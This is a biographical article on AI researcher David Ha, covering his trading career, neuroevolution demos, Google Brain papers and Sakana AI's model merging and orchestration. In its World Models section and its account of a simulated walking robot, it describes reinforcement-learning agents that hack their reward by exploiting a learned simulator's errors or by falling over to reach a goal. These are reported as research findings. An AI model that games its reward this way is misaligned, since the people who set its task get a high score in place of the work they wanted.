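# David Ha: from Goldman Sachs trader to Google Brain and Sakana AI

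## Toronto, Goldman Sachs and a machine-learning blog, to 2016

According to The Star's *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech* (2025), David Ha, who writes online as hardmaru, is a Hong Kong-born Canadian and longtime resident of Japan who traded derivatives for Goldman Sachs before becoming an artificial-intelligence researcher. In 2023 he founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI with Llion Jones, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind current language models), and Ren Ito, a former Japanese foreign ministry official. The company publishes AI research and builds systems for Japanese businesses and public bodies, and Ha was still its chief executive when he opened its Tokyo symposium in October 2026, as Sakana AI (2026) reported.

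### From control systems to interest rates

Ha studied engineering science at the University of Toronto, where he worked on control systems, signals and neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. His laboratory was close to that of Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Ha recalled in a Lux Capital podcast interview, *How an anonymous blog during the neural network winter led to Japan's...*, that nobody cared about Hinton or his subject at the time. Technical jobs were scarce after the dot-com crash. In the library, Ha found a book on pricing derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond price or an interest rate. He liked that the appendix had computer code. He then sat in on an MBA class taught by Alan White and John Hull,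 who wrote the standard textbook on derivatives, and worked through all their exercises.

His biographies differ slightly on his degrees. He took his first degree in 2003 and a master's in mathematical finance in 2004, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T alum David Ha named to Time100 AI 2025* (2025). An older profile, Mediacity Seoul's *David Ha*, instead lists a graduate degree in applied mathematics, perhaps the same degree described more loosely. The Milken Institute's *David Ha* lists a doctorate from the University of Tokyo, which the Toronto notice does not mention.

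The dates of Ha's time at Goldman Sachs are also uncertain. He spent eight years at the bank and quit in 2016, according to eFinancialCareers' *I left my job as a Goldman Sachs MD to work in AI* (2023), so he would have joined in about 2008. Ha told Lux Capital that he came to Japan planning to stay for two years and stayed for ten. Neither account covers the period right after his master's degree. He certainly became a managing director. Sakana AI and the Milken Institute describe him as head of interest-rate trading in Japan, eFinancialCareers as co-head of macro trading, and Mediacity Seoul as one of those who ran fixed-income trading. These fields overlap heavily, so the sources mainly disagree about whether he ran the desk alone.

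### What trading taught him

Much of what Ha says he learned at the bank is about how models fail. An options trader needs a probability distribution for future prices, and the textbook choice is the Gaussian bell curve, with each day's move independent of the last. Under those assumptions, a daily move of five standard deviations or more should happen about once in 7,000 years of trading. In real markets, such moves are much more common. Ha, who traded through the financial crisis, told Lux Capital that traders learn "how the math doesn't work". He thinks many machine-learning academics miss that even a distribution estimated from real data may stop holding once somebody uses the system.

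The other lesson was that a desk at a large bank moves the price with its own orders, while a private investor can take the price as given. Ha connects this with George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which deBoer-Jones, in *AI's Creation of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Continues a Trend*, defines as a two-way feedback loop between the perceptions of market participants and the underlying state of the economy. The theory goes further than saying that large orders move prices. If investors lose faith in a company and sell its bonds, the price falls and the company has to pay more to borrow. Its finances then get worse, so the investors were right, partly because they sold. Ha's own example was Soros's bet against the pound, which forced the Bank of England to change its policy. According to Ha, Soros maintains that he only hastened something that was going to happen anyway.

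Ha applies this idea to AI. Researchers usually test a model in a fixed game or on a fixed benchmark, such as ImageNet's labelled photographs, which stay the same whatever the model answers. He argues that outside the laboratory, agents change the environment they are learning about, so much that the two become hard to tell apart. He would therefore rather study how models interact with their surroundings and each other than train one to get the top score on a single task.

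The parallel fits a trading program or a population of competing agents well, but it fits reading X-rays badly, because a diagnosis does not change whether a bone is broken. Ha also grants that chasing benchmarks is useful, because enough small improvements add up to a breakthrough. He drew the parallel in hindsight, as a chief executive talking to Lux Capital, which had just led a $30 million investment in his company.

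### The library and the blog

Goldman's office was in the Roppongi Hills complex, and lunch breaks were long. After two years of buying lunch there, Ha had enough loyalty points for free entry to a private library above the trading floor. He read Christopher Bishop's textbook on probabilistic machine learning, and papers by Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who evolves neural networks. He also worked through online courses and Hinton's teaching material.

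Ha thought he would learn more by building things, and he chose JavaScript because it needs only a laptop and a text editor and anyone can run the result in a browser. He felt unable to publish under his real name, so he started a blog, otoro.net, named after a cut of tuna, and wrote it as hardmaru. Because he had only one MacBook and no hope of beating the record on ImageNet, he pursued whatever seemed new and interesting and let his readers tell him what worked. He still argues that a demo is worth more than a table of results, since strangers can play with it and find flaws in the researcher's approach.

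### Neural Slime Volleyball

One of these demos, Neural Slime Volleyball, went online in March 2015 and reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers. It copies an old browser game in which two blobs knock a ball over a fence, and it is small enough to illustrate the field's basic terms.

A neural network controls each player. Its inputs are the position and velocity of the agent, of the ball and of the opponent, which makes twelve numbers if each has a horizontal and a vertical part. Three output units stand for forward, backward and jump, and each triggers its move when its value passes 0.75. Four more units control nothing directly. Their values go back in as inputs at the next moment, which gives the network a little memory. Each of the seven units does the same sum:

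output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + b)

The x's are the twelve readings from the game and the four values fed back, the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number, and tanh squeezes the total to between −1 and +1. Each of the seven units has seventeen adjustable numbers, making 119 in all, and a good player differs from a hopeless one only in the values of these numbers.

Gradient descent is the usual way to find good weights. It repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and backpropagation computes those directions. This is simple when every example comes with a right answer, but in volleyball nobody can say what the right move was at a given moment in a rally, only who won at the end. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions, and many of its methods still use gradients. Ha used neuroevolution, which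 needs no gradients because it keeps the best networks in a population and varies them.

Ha started with random weights and gave the networks no tactics. Each network played ten random opponents from the same population, gaining a point for a win and losing one for a defeat. A game that lasted longer than 20 seconds counted as a tie and scored nothing. The top 20% survived, and the program replaced the rest with their offspring, made by crossover (mixing the weights of two parents) and mutation (changing some weights at random). As its opponents got better, a network had to play better to survive, so its environment consisted of other agents, as in Ha's later remarks about markets.

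After a few hundred generations, Ha could no longer beat the resulting agent. Within days, he told other programmers that the court was too small and that even a hand-written agent could avoid losing most of the time, so his failure to beat the evolved one is limited evidence of its skill. He recommended a version with a larger court for comparing methods.

In May 2015 Ha published a second demo, which let visitors watch the evolution from the beginning. In each generation, 100 agents each played eight games of 20 seconds. Ha wrote that 100 generations came to 18 hours of play, but he probably meant 18 days, because his figures give 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours, for a single generation. He also wrote that a night of computing simulated decades of play. His machine ran 100 generations in 20 to 30 seconds, so that claim is correct only if 100 generations represent about 18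 days.

### The argument with Karpathy

Ha had built the game on ConvNetJS, a library by Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later a leading researcher at OpenAI and Tesla. On 1 April 2015, Ha announced the game on the library's mailing list in a post titled *slime volleyball game AI using convnetjs and reinforcement learning* (hardmaru, 2015). He posted under the pseudonym hardmaru but signed the message "Dave".

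Karpathy liked the game but thought that gradient-based reinforcement learning could have done the job "without all this evolution mambo jambo", though with a little more effort. He suggested policy gradients, which make actions that led to good results more likely, or a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action.

Ha partly agreed. He had first tried the library's DQN on the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, but gave up after a few weeks and got evolution to work instead. He accepted that DQN would probably do just as well at volleyball, and Karpathy admitted that these methods were fragile and needed someone who knew how to debug them. So far, Ha's reasons for using evolution were practical, and they were fair ones for a self-taught programmer with a day job.

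On 6 April Ha also objected to gradient methods in principle, writing that they are likely to get stuck in a local optimum, where any small change to the weights makes the result worse even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Evolution may be slow, he wrote, but it tries out a large part of the possible solutions.

His own experiments counted against this argument. On 10 March he had reported on the blog that his simple evolutionary trainer always got stuck in a local optimum, where it learned to swing a double pendulum upright but never to keep it there, so he had switched to a more elaborate evolutionary method. A population explores more solutions than a single network, but it can also converge on a mediocre one. The better method for a given problem is therefore the one that finds a good solution with less computing. Ha proposed a match between a DQN player and his evolved one,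 but nobody in the thread reported playing it. He has not dropped the objection, and a much later interview on the podcast Eye on A.I. has a chapter on why gradient descent gets stuck.

He also told Karpathy that he hoped to combine the two approaches, using evolution to propose candidate networks, including their structure, and gradient methods to fine-tune them. Louis Smit, another member of the list, suggested a network that simulates a few steps ahead before the agent decides what to do. Smit also suggested a limit of three touches per side, and Ha responded only to that idea. Simulating future steps later became central to Ha's work at Google.

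### Invented characters and evolved networks

Ha also used gradient descent. In December 2015 he used it to train a network to generate new kanji, the Chinese characters of written Japanese. He trained it on about 11,000 real characters, stored as pen strokes in the correct order. At each step the network gave probabilities for where the pen would go next and for whether it would stay on the paper, lift, or finish the character. The program picked a movement at random according to those probabilities and fed it back into the network.

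At first the network kept drawing without stopping. Characters end only about once in a hundred steps, so failing to predict endings barely raised its average error. Ha multiplied the error on the pen's state by 10 whenever a stroke ended and by 100 whenever a character ended. After that, most of the output looked like plausible kanji that do not exist. He considered generating things a better sign of understanding than classifying them, since many people can read characters they can no longer write. He named the program sketch-rnn and reused the name at Google.

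In May 2016 Ha released Backprop NEAT, the combination he had described to Karpathy. NEAT, short for Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies, is Stanley's method for evolving both the structure and the weights of a network. It starts with inputs connected directly to outputs, and mutations then add a connection or insert a new unit into an existing connection. Every connection has a label, so the program can match up two networks with different structures and cross them. Ha thought it wasteful to evolve the weights where backpropagation was available, so he used evolution for the structure and gradient descent for the weights.

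The task was to separate two classes of points on a plane, such as one circle inside another or two spirals. Ha kept 100 networks in five groups of similar ones, so that unusual designs had time to develop before they competed with the strongest. Each network got 600 rounds of backpropagation before the program gave it a score, which combined the remaining error with a penalty for connections. The penalty grew with the square root of their number, so early additions raised it more than later ones. The networks received only the two coordinates and a constant as inputs, and evolution had to find any useful transformation of them. For the circles, it tended to select units that compute squares, sines or absolute values, which suit a symmetrical pattern.

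This was a demonstration on toy problems, and Ha did not compare it with expert-designed networks for the same data. He also noticed that gradient descent affected which structures evolution kept. If backpropagation failed to find the right weights, a network scored badly and was eliminated, even if its structure could have fit the points perfectly. The hybrid therefore still had the problem with local optima that he had raised a year before. In the same post he conceded that evolving the weights themselves does not scale well beyond about a thousand connections. He now wanted to use evolution to design small building blocks for much larger networks, which gradient descent would train.

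Ha told Lux Capital that Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, wrote to him about the Backprop NEAT post on his anonymous blog, and that Doug Eck, who was starting a Google project on machine learning for art and music, wrote about Ha's creative experiments. Both encouraged him to apply for a research job, and he joined through the new Google Brain Residency, which was open to people without the usual doctorate. He told eFinancialCareers that he was bored at Goldman Sachs, that he spent more time managing people than trading, and that his savings let him take the risk of leaving. He quit in 2016 and moved to California.

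## Research at Google Brain, 2016 to 2022

The Google Brain Residency was a 12-month programme for people who wanted to start a career in machine-learning research. *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (Google Research, 2018) gives the size of the first class as 27. They arrived in June 2016, and *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) describes a mixture of new graduates, people with doctorates and people with years in industry. Ha told Lux Capital that the residency was like graduate school and that he would have paid to attend. Doug Eck became his mentor, and Eck's art and music project, Magenta, shaped much of what Ha did next.

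Ha worked in California until 2018. He and a few colleagues then wrote a four-page proposal explaining why Google should let them move to Japan, and Google agreed. He started and led a small Brain team in the company's Shibuya office in Tokyo, which already had translation researchers. He liked the time difference, which kept him out of many meetings in California. He spent six and a half years at Google in all. His biographies list a doctorate from the University of Tokyo.

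### HyperNetworks

During the residency, Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, used one network to generate the weights of another. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) gives the idea in two lines:

θ = g(z)
y = f(x; θ)

Here f is the network that does the task and θ represents its weights. The hypernetwork g produces those weights from z, which may be a description of the task or the current state of a recurrent network (one that carries information from each step to the next). During training, the error passes back through f into g, so gradient descent adjusts g.

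Ha and his co-authors compared g to a genotype and f to the body that grows from it. They knew of HyperNEAT, a similar method from neuroevolution, but trained their version by backpropagation because it was usually faster. Their method came close to the best results of the time in predicting text, generating handwriting and translating. In image recognition it needed fewer adjustable numbers, but its results were only respectable. Ha and his colleagues coined the name "hypernetworks", though in 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, had published a network that changed another network's weights. The method is still in use. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) covers hypernetworks that turn a task description, a class label or random noise into weights.

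### sketch-rnn

In *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, Ha and Eck (2017) extended the program that had generated made-up kanji to drawings of everyday things. The drawings came from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game in which players have less than 20 seconds to draw a given object. The dataset initially had 75 classes, such as cats and fire engines, each with 70,000 training examples.

The program stores a drawing as a list of pen movements, each written as five numbers (Δx, Δy, p₁, p₂, p₃). The first two are the horizontal and vertical distances from the previous point. One of the other three is 1 and the rest are 0, and the position of the 1 shows whether the pen stays on the paper, lifts, or has finished the drawing.

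An encoder reads this list forwards and backwards and compresses it into 128 numbers, called a latent vector, with some random noise added. Because of the noise, the decoder, which is the second half of the program, cannot copy the original and has to rely on its general features. The decoder picks one random movement after another, as the kanji program did, but the latent vector now influences every step. A setting called the temperature controls how random each pick is, and near zero the decoder always takes the most probable movement.

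Ha and Eck used gradient descent to train both halves together, reducing both the mismatch between predicted and real pen movements and a penalty for latent vectors that stray from a standard bell-curve distribution. The penalty leaves fewer gaps between the vectors of different drawings, so a vector halfway between two drawings usually decodes into something sensible. They also dropped the multipliers of 10 and 100 that had taught the kanji program when to stop, calling them "inelegant and inadequate". Instead, they padded every drawing with end signals to the length of the longest one.

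In *Teaching Machines to Draw*, Ha (2017) described a model trained only on drawings of cats. It redrew a three-eyed cat with two eyes and turned a toothbrush into a cat-like figure with long whiskers. A model trained on cats and pigs could gradually change a cat's head into a whole pig. In the same model, subtracting the vector for a pig's head from the vector for a whole pig, then adding the vector for a cat's head, produced a whole cat. The decoder alone could finish an incomplete sketch in several ways.

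Drawings of more than about 300 points were hard to learn, and a model trained on all 75 classes at once produced incoherent mixtures. Most of the evidence for the other claims is pictures that the authors chose. They warned that the numerical score is a poor guide to quality, since most of the points in a face belong to its outline, so a drawing can score well even when the eyes and mouth are jumbled.

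### World Models

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe next, so the agent can plan or train inside the prediction. Schmidhuber proposed such agents in 1990. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber rebuilt the idea with newer networks and tried it on two video games. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, came out that September and listed Ha's affiliation as Google Brain, Tokyo.

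The agent has three parts, with these sizes in the first game, a car race seen from above:

- **Vision**, with 4,348,547 weights, compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a code z of 32 numbers. It learns by trying to reconstruct the frame from the code.
- **Memory**, with 422,368 weights, is a recurrent network that predicts the next code. It keeps a hidden state h of 256 numbers, which summarises what has happened so far, and computes the probability P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), where a is the action the agent takes.
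- **The controller**, with 867 weights, chooses the action: aₜ = W[zₜ, hₜ] + b.

The controller has 32 + 256 = 288 inputs and three outputs, for steering, accelerating and braking. Each output needs 288 weights and one constant, so the controller has 3 × 289 = 867 parameters.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained vision and memory by backpropagation, because each output could be compared with a correct answer, the real frame for vision and the real next code for memory. Training each took less than an hour on one graphics chip. The controller, like the volleyball players, received only a final score, so they trained it with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It draws a population of candidate weights at random, then shifts the distribution towards those that scored best. CMA-ES works well up to a few thousand weights, so they kept the controller small. Each generation had 64 candidates, and each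 was tested on 16 drives.

The race counts as solved when an agent averages 900 points over 100 random tracks. With vision alone, the controller averaged 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. An extra layer in the controller raised this to 788, and adding the memory brought it to 906, the first reported solution. Among earlier gradient-based agents, a DQN had scored 343 and A3C agents 591 to 652, while the best entry on the public leaderboard had scored 838. Other people had reported these scores, one apparently in a Stanford course project, so the comparison does not show how well a carefully tuned competing agent could have done.

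The car only read the memory's hidden state, which already contains information about what is likely to come next, rather than simulating the future before acting, as Louis Smit had suggested to Ha in 2015. Its controller also evolved in the real game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the controller was trained on the model's predictions, but that is true only of the second game.

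### Training inside the dream

The second game was a level of the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player can only dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as a solution. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the memory to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. The model could then replace the game, and they called this replacement a dream. They evolved a controller of 1,088 weights in the dream and only then ran it in the real game.

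In early experiments the agent exploited the dream by moving so that the monsters never fired, or so that their fireballs vanished as they formed, neither of which works in Doom itself. The model only approximated the game, and was least reliable in situations that random play had seldom reached. The controller could also read the memory's entire hidden state, much like a player with access to the game's internal variables. This was a small case of reward hacking, since evolution rewarded whatever raised the score, including exploiting the model's mistakes.

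Their remedy was the temperature setting from sketch-rnn. A higher temperature makes the dream more random, so a trick that depends on one particular error stops working reliably. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
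| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the dream monsters never fired. The agent got a nearly perfect score in the dream but did worse in Doom than random play, which averaged 210. At 1.15 it beat the leaderboard score of 820, though its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556. At 1.30 the dream was so hard that the agent learned less, but it played more consistently.

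Randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit but did not remove them. The right amount depends on the game and can be found only by testing controllers in the real environment, which weakens the claim that the agent learned entirely in a dream. Ha and Schmidhuber recognised that random play gives enough data only for simple games. For harder ones, they proposed a loop in which the agent explores, improves the model with what it finds, and trains again.

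A separate problem was that the vision part learned to compress pictures without any information about the task, so it reproduced brick patterns on Doom's walls but missed tiles on the race track. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), Tang, Nguyen and Ha added black bars to the sides of the racing screen. The bars hid nothing important, but the world-model driver's average score dropped from 901 to 166.

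### Weight Agnostic Neural Networks

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) studied how much a network can do through its wiring alone. Their search started with sparse networks. Mutations added connections and units, as in NEAT, or changed the function that a unit computes. The search gave every connection in a network the same weight, rather than adjusting weights individually, and tested the network with six such weights between −2 and 2. Networks that performed well on average and had few connections were the most likely to reproduce.

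They had first tried giving each connection its own random weight. This seemed to work until they found that a bug had set all the weights to the same random value. They then made the single shared value their method.

The table gives average scores on three tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, walking on two legs, and the car race. The ordinary networks are hand-designed and come from earlier work.

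| Task and network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Weights tuned individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole, ordinary | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walker, evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walker, ordinary | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car, evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Car, ordinary | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The evolved wiring contributes to performance, since an ordinary network with a single shared weight is useless. The walker's network used 210 connections, compared with 2,804 in the standard design. But the name "weight agnostic" is too strong. The evolved networks also failed when each connection had its own random weight, mainly because they depend on the weights having consistent signs. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) addressed that harder case and found working subnetworks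 inside standard networks with random weights, though each subnetwork worked only with its original weights.

Tuning the individual weights also removed most of the advantage, and the ordinary networks then scored slightly higher on two of the three tasks. The evolved driver worked without the memory model, but its view of the track still came from a vision network trained by gradient descent.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the evolved network classified 91.9% of images correctly with its best shared weight and 94.2% with trained weights. A simple linear model gets 91.6%, and a small convolutional network gets 99.3%. People have refined convolutional networks for images for decades, and Gaier and Ha wrote that matching them would have been "an almost embarrassing achievement". They hoped to discover new building blocks that gradient descent might not find.

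### Fewer inputs, shuffled inputs

Tang and colleagues then evolved an entire agent, including its vision, with only 3,667 weights. The agent cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches. It ranks them using self-attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate the parts of an input to each other. Each patch distributes a total score of 1 among all the patches, and only the positions of the ten highest-scoring patches reach the controller. Backpropagation cannot easily handle the abrupt step of selecting the top ten, so the team used CMA-ES.

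The agent averaged 914 in the car race and 1,125 in Doom, slightly more than the world-model agent in both. The paper's claim of a thousand times fewer weights is correct in comparison with the world-model agent, which had 4.7 million. A gradient-trained competitor had 445,955, about 120 times as many as the new agent. The paper calls the agent self-interpretable because anyone can see which patches it selected, mostly road edges in the car race and fireballs and monsters in Doom. The patches show where the agent looks but do not explain why it chooses a particular action.

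It handled the black bars easily, with an average score of 900. But in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) replaced the grass beside the track with four different pictures, and the agent's average score fell below zero on all of them.

Their new agent sends each input to its own copy of the same small network. An attention layer then adds up the copies' messages, so the order of the inputs does not affect the result. Shuffling the five inputs of a pole-balancing task cut an ordinary network's score from 593 to 38, while the new agent's stayed at about 471. A racing agent with this layer scored between 171 and 661 on the four picture backgrounds. The trade-off was a lower score on the normal track, 801 against 901. Agents of this kind also need time to work out which input is which, and in the video game Pong one lost almost every point when the screen was reshuffled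 every 25 steps.

### Evolution against gradient training

By now Ha's case for evolution was more practical than in his 2015 argument with Andrej Karpathy. Evolution needs only a final score, runs easily on many machines, and can train parts that have no usable gradient. The 3,667-weight agent is his best example. Tang and colleagues compared it with PPO, a popular gradient-based method, which averaged 865 in the car race. PPO's score was below the agent's 914 but far above the gradient-based scores in *World Models*, so much of the gap in 2018 was probably due to weak competitors.

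Evolution can also train more than a few thousand weights. Sebastian Risi and Kenneth Stanley evolved all three parts of a world-model agent together and scored 903 in the car race, as Tang and colleagues reported. The same method failed at Doom until they added a second objective that kept the population diverse. Populations can also get stuck, as Ha's had with the double pendulum.

Tang and Ha compared evolution with gradient descent most directly in an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. Their evolved agent scored 2,576 with shuffled inputs. They then used gradient descent to train an identical network to copy a teacher that evolution had already trained. It scored 2,034, with very uneven results, but a larger network trained the same way about matched the evolved agent, at 2,579. Evolution used 256 processors for five days. Gradient descent used one graphics chip for the same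 time, but needed the trained teacher first.

Backpropagation's advantage over evolution should increase with network size, because a trial in evolution produces one score for the whole network, while backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight. In the 2018 car racer, evolution set fewer than one weight in 5,000. All these experiments used small games or simple recognition tasks, so they give little reason to think that small evolved networks could replace large gradient-trained ones at tasks such as writing or translation.

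Better hardware helps evolution somewhat. In 2022 Tang, Yingtao Tian and Ha published EvoJAX, a tool for neuroevolution on accelerator chips. *evosax* (2022), which introduced a separate library, explains that such chips help because evolution has to score whole batches of candidates, often several times each, and the chips can do this in parallel. Later work of this kind includes *TensorNEAT* (2025), a version of NEAT for graphics chips.

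World models are now used much more widely. The Dreamer series of agents merged vision and memory into one jointly trained model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. The agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using a simulator learned from recordings, without playing the game during training. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts Dreamer's design to predict whether a trained agent will fail in a given situation before anyone runs the real test.

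## Stability AI, Sakana AI and the case against relying on scale

In late 2022 Ha left Google for Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. He was head of research when he resigned in June 2023. Ren Ito, the chief operating officer, left at about the same time. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Head of Research Resigns From Startup* (2023) reported that Emad Mostaque, the chief executive, said Ito was "let go" as part of a broader change of leadership.

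In July, Ha and Ito founded Sakana AI with Llion Jones. Ha became chief executive and Jones chief technology officer. The founding team of nine included two more people from Stability AI, Takuya Akiba and Makoto Shing, and Yujin Tang, who had worked with Ha on evolved agents at Google. *Sakana* is Japanese for fish, and the logo shows a school of fish with one red fish swimming away from the rest. According to Sakana AI, the school represents collective intelligence and the red fish represents a wish to avoid doing what everyone else does.

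### Investors and products

Lux Capital led the $30 million seed round, with Khosla Ventures, NTT, KDDI and Sony among the other investors. Josh Wolfe of Lux said that everyone else was chasing "yesterday's transformer architectures" and that he wanted to back whatever came next. Vinod Khosla instead expected most countries to want their own foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) for national security and to suit local languages and values. A country could build such a model with existing technology, so Khosla's bet, unlike Wolfe's, didn't depend on a new kind of AI.

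In 2024 Sakana AI raised about $200 million more from Nvidia and large Japanese companies, including the country's three biggest banks. That September, press reports put its value at $1.5 billion. The next round opened in November 2025 with $135 million at a valuation of $2.65 billion, according to Envisioning. Google invested in January 2026. Sakana AI now says that the round raised $200 million and valued the company at $2.7 billion including the new money, and that it has raised $412 million since its founding. In-Q-Tel, which makes strategic investments for the US government, is also a shareholder.

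The company began by building custom systems for Japanese firms such as the bank MUFG and the broker Daiwa Securities. In 2026 it also launched its own products: a chatbot, a research agent called Marlin that writes business reports, and the Namazu and Fugu models described below. In November it set up a defence and intelligence subsidiary, which Ito runs, and a security research group, which Ha leads with Akihiro Umegai. It also opened an applied research lab that will start with finance and economics. When it announced the lab, the company described reflexivity, the idea Ha took from his trading years, as a feature of human systems.

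### Intelligence from constraint

Ha made his case against relying on scale when he opened the company's Tokyo symposium in October 2026. He said that current AI improves through abundance, while biological intelligence came from scarcity, because evolution favours whatever does more with less. He cited brains, language and culture as evidence. A Japanese company with limited resources, he argued, should therefore look for its own approach. He also praised Nintendo, which succeeded with fun games without needing the best hardware.

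Ha also argues that few assets in history have lost value as quickly as foundation models. A model loses much of its value as soon as somebody releases a better or cheaper one, which may happen before the older model has earned back the cost of training. He admitted that this is a real difficulty for someone whose company makes such models.

His favourite example is a simulated robot learning to walk on two legs. According to Sakana AI, Ha limited the robot's size and energy use, and the program produced a small walker that moved like an insect. When he removed the limits, it designed a giant with no brain that reached the exit by falling over. Ha concluded that an AI needs constraints to have a brain at all. He said the experiment took place more than ten years ago, but his work on agent design, in which a walker learned both its body shape and how to control it, dates from 2018.

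The story is good evidence for the narrower claim that limits on a design can prevent reward hacking. The giant robot was a case of reward hacking because it reached the exit without walking, and the limits on size and energy prevented this. But those limits applied to the robot, not to the computing used to find it, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a laboratory with fewer chips will have better ideas.

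The comparison with biology has the same weakness. A human brain runs on very little energy, but producing it took hundreds of millions of years of selection among an enormous number of animals. That resembles a training run that uses a great deal of computation to produce a model that needs little to run. The company concedes in its funding announcement that it is debatable whether intelligence requires scarce resources.

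Sakana AI (2026) made a more technical version of the argument in September 2026, when it introduced its Frontier Intelligence Group, which works on long-term and speculative ideas. The group argues that today's systems still state falsehoods with confidence, do badly in truly new situations, and use a great deal of energy, while animals learn continuously from far less data. It would therefore be surprised if no major breakthroughs were left. In one project, the group trained networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation. The group also warns that a new approach may look worse than the current one at first, as neural networks did for decades. That is fair as history, but it makes the group's position hard to test, because any disappointing result can count as an early stage.

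### Merging models

Developers build a foundation model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of text, usually by predicting what comes next. Post-training then adapts it to particular uses or values, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or use tools. Pre-training is the expensive stage, and Sakana AI tried to avoid that expense in much of its early work.

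The company's first well-known method, evolutionary model merging, appeared in early 2024. It builds a new model from existing ones in two ways. One is to mix their weights. If two parent models, A and B, have the same structure, layer *l* of the child can be, in the simplest version:

Wₗ = aₗAₗ + bₗBₗ

The numbers aₗ and bₗ set how much each parent contributes to that layer. The other method keeps the weights unchanged and alters the path data takes through the layers, so it might pass through some layers of A, then some of B, then A again.

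An evolutionary algorithm searches for the recipe, scoring each set of mixing proportions or each route by how well the resulting model does on sample problems. Two parents with 32 layers each need only 64 mixing proportions, even if each parent has billions of weights. Gradient descent has already set those weights, so the search is small enough for the evolutionary methods Ha had used at Google.

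Merging is most useful when the parent models have different strengths. Sacra's *Sakana's Model Merge for Regional Markets* gives the example of combining an English model that reasons well with a model that knows a local language. Sakana AI did this for Japanese, and the merged model outperformed much larger Japanese models of the time on benchmarks. This was a good result for the price, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring models can overfit its sample problems, so only scores on problems not used in the search count.

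The price was also low because other people had paid to train the parent models. Merging can combine one model's Japanese with another's mathematics, but it cannot add facts that neither model learned. If everyone stopped pre-training and only merged, the supply of new parent models would run out.

### Orchestration and Fugu

Orchestration combines models while they are running, without changing them, so it also works with models whose weights are secret. Sakana AI's main product of this kind is Fugu, which it launched in 2026. A user sends a request to what looks like a single model. Fugu, itself a language model, either answers directly or assembles a team from a pool of other companies' models. It decides which model does what, has the work checked, and combines the results into one answer. It can also call copies of itself. The method builds on two research papers and still draws partly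 on evolution, as the title of one, *TRINITY: An Evolved LLM Coordinator*, indicates.

According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, the stronger version of the system, Fugu Ultra, matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning benchmarks. Neither was among the models Fugu draws on, so if the comparison is right, a team of weaker models did as well as a stronger single one. That would support Ha's view that intelligence lies in the group rather than the individual. But Sakana AI tested only its own system and took the other scores from the models' providers, whose test conditions may have differed.

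Orchestration also needs computing power. It moves some of the computing from training to use, since several models may work on one request. Similarly, Marlin's most thorough mode consults about seven times as many sources as its basic one and uses three times as many credits. The company says that results do not improve in proportion to the computing used, because it is hard to judge which answer is better in open-ended research.

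The other argument for Fugu is political. In the launch announcement, Sakana cites US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as proof that access to a foreign model can disappear overnight. If one provider cuts off its service, Fugu can send the work to others. This protects customers if they lose one supplier, but much less if a government restricts all of its country's AI companies at once. Fugu would then have to rely on the remaining models, whose quality would depend on who had paid to train them.

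### The evidence for scale

Sakana AI has published some of the better evidence against its founder's position. In November 2026 it released JFinBench, a set of 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial qualification exams, including those for accountants and tax advisers. Because the exams were recent, models were less likely to have seen the questions in training. The company tested 12 models, first from memory and then with web access and a computer terminal. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for six of them.

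| Model | Weights public | From memory | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 93.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Yes | 57.7 | 87.6 |

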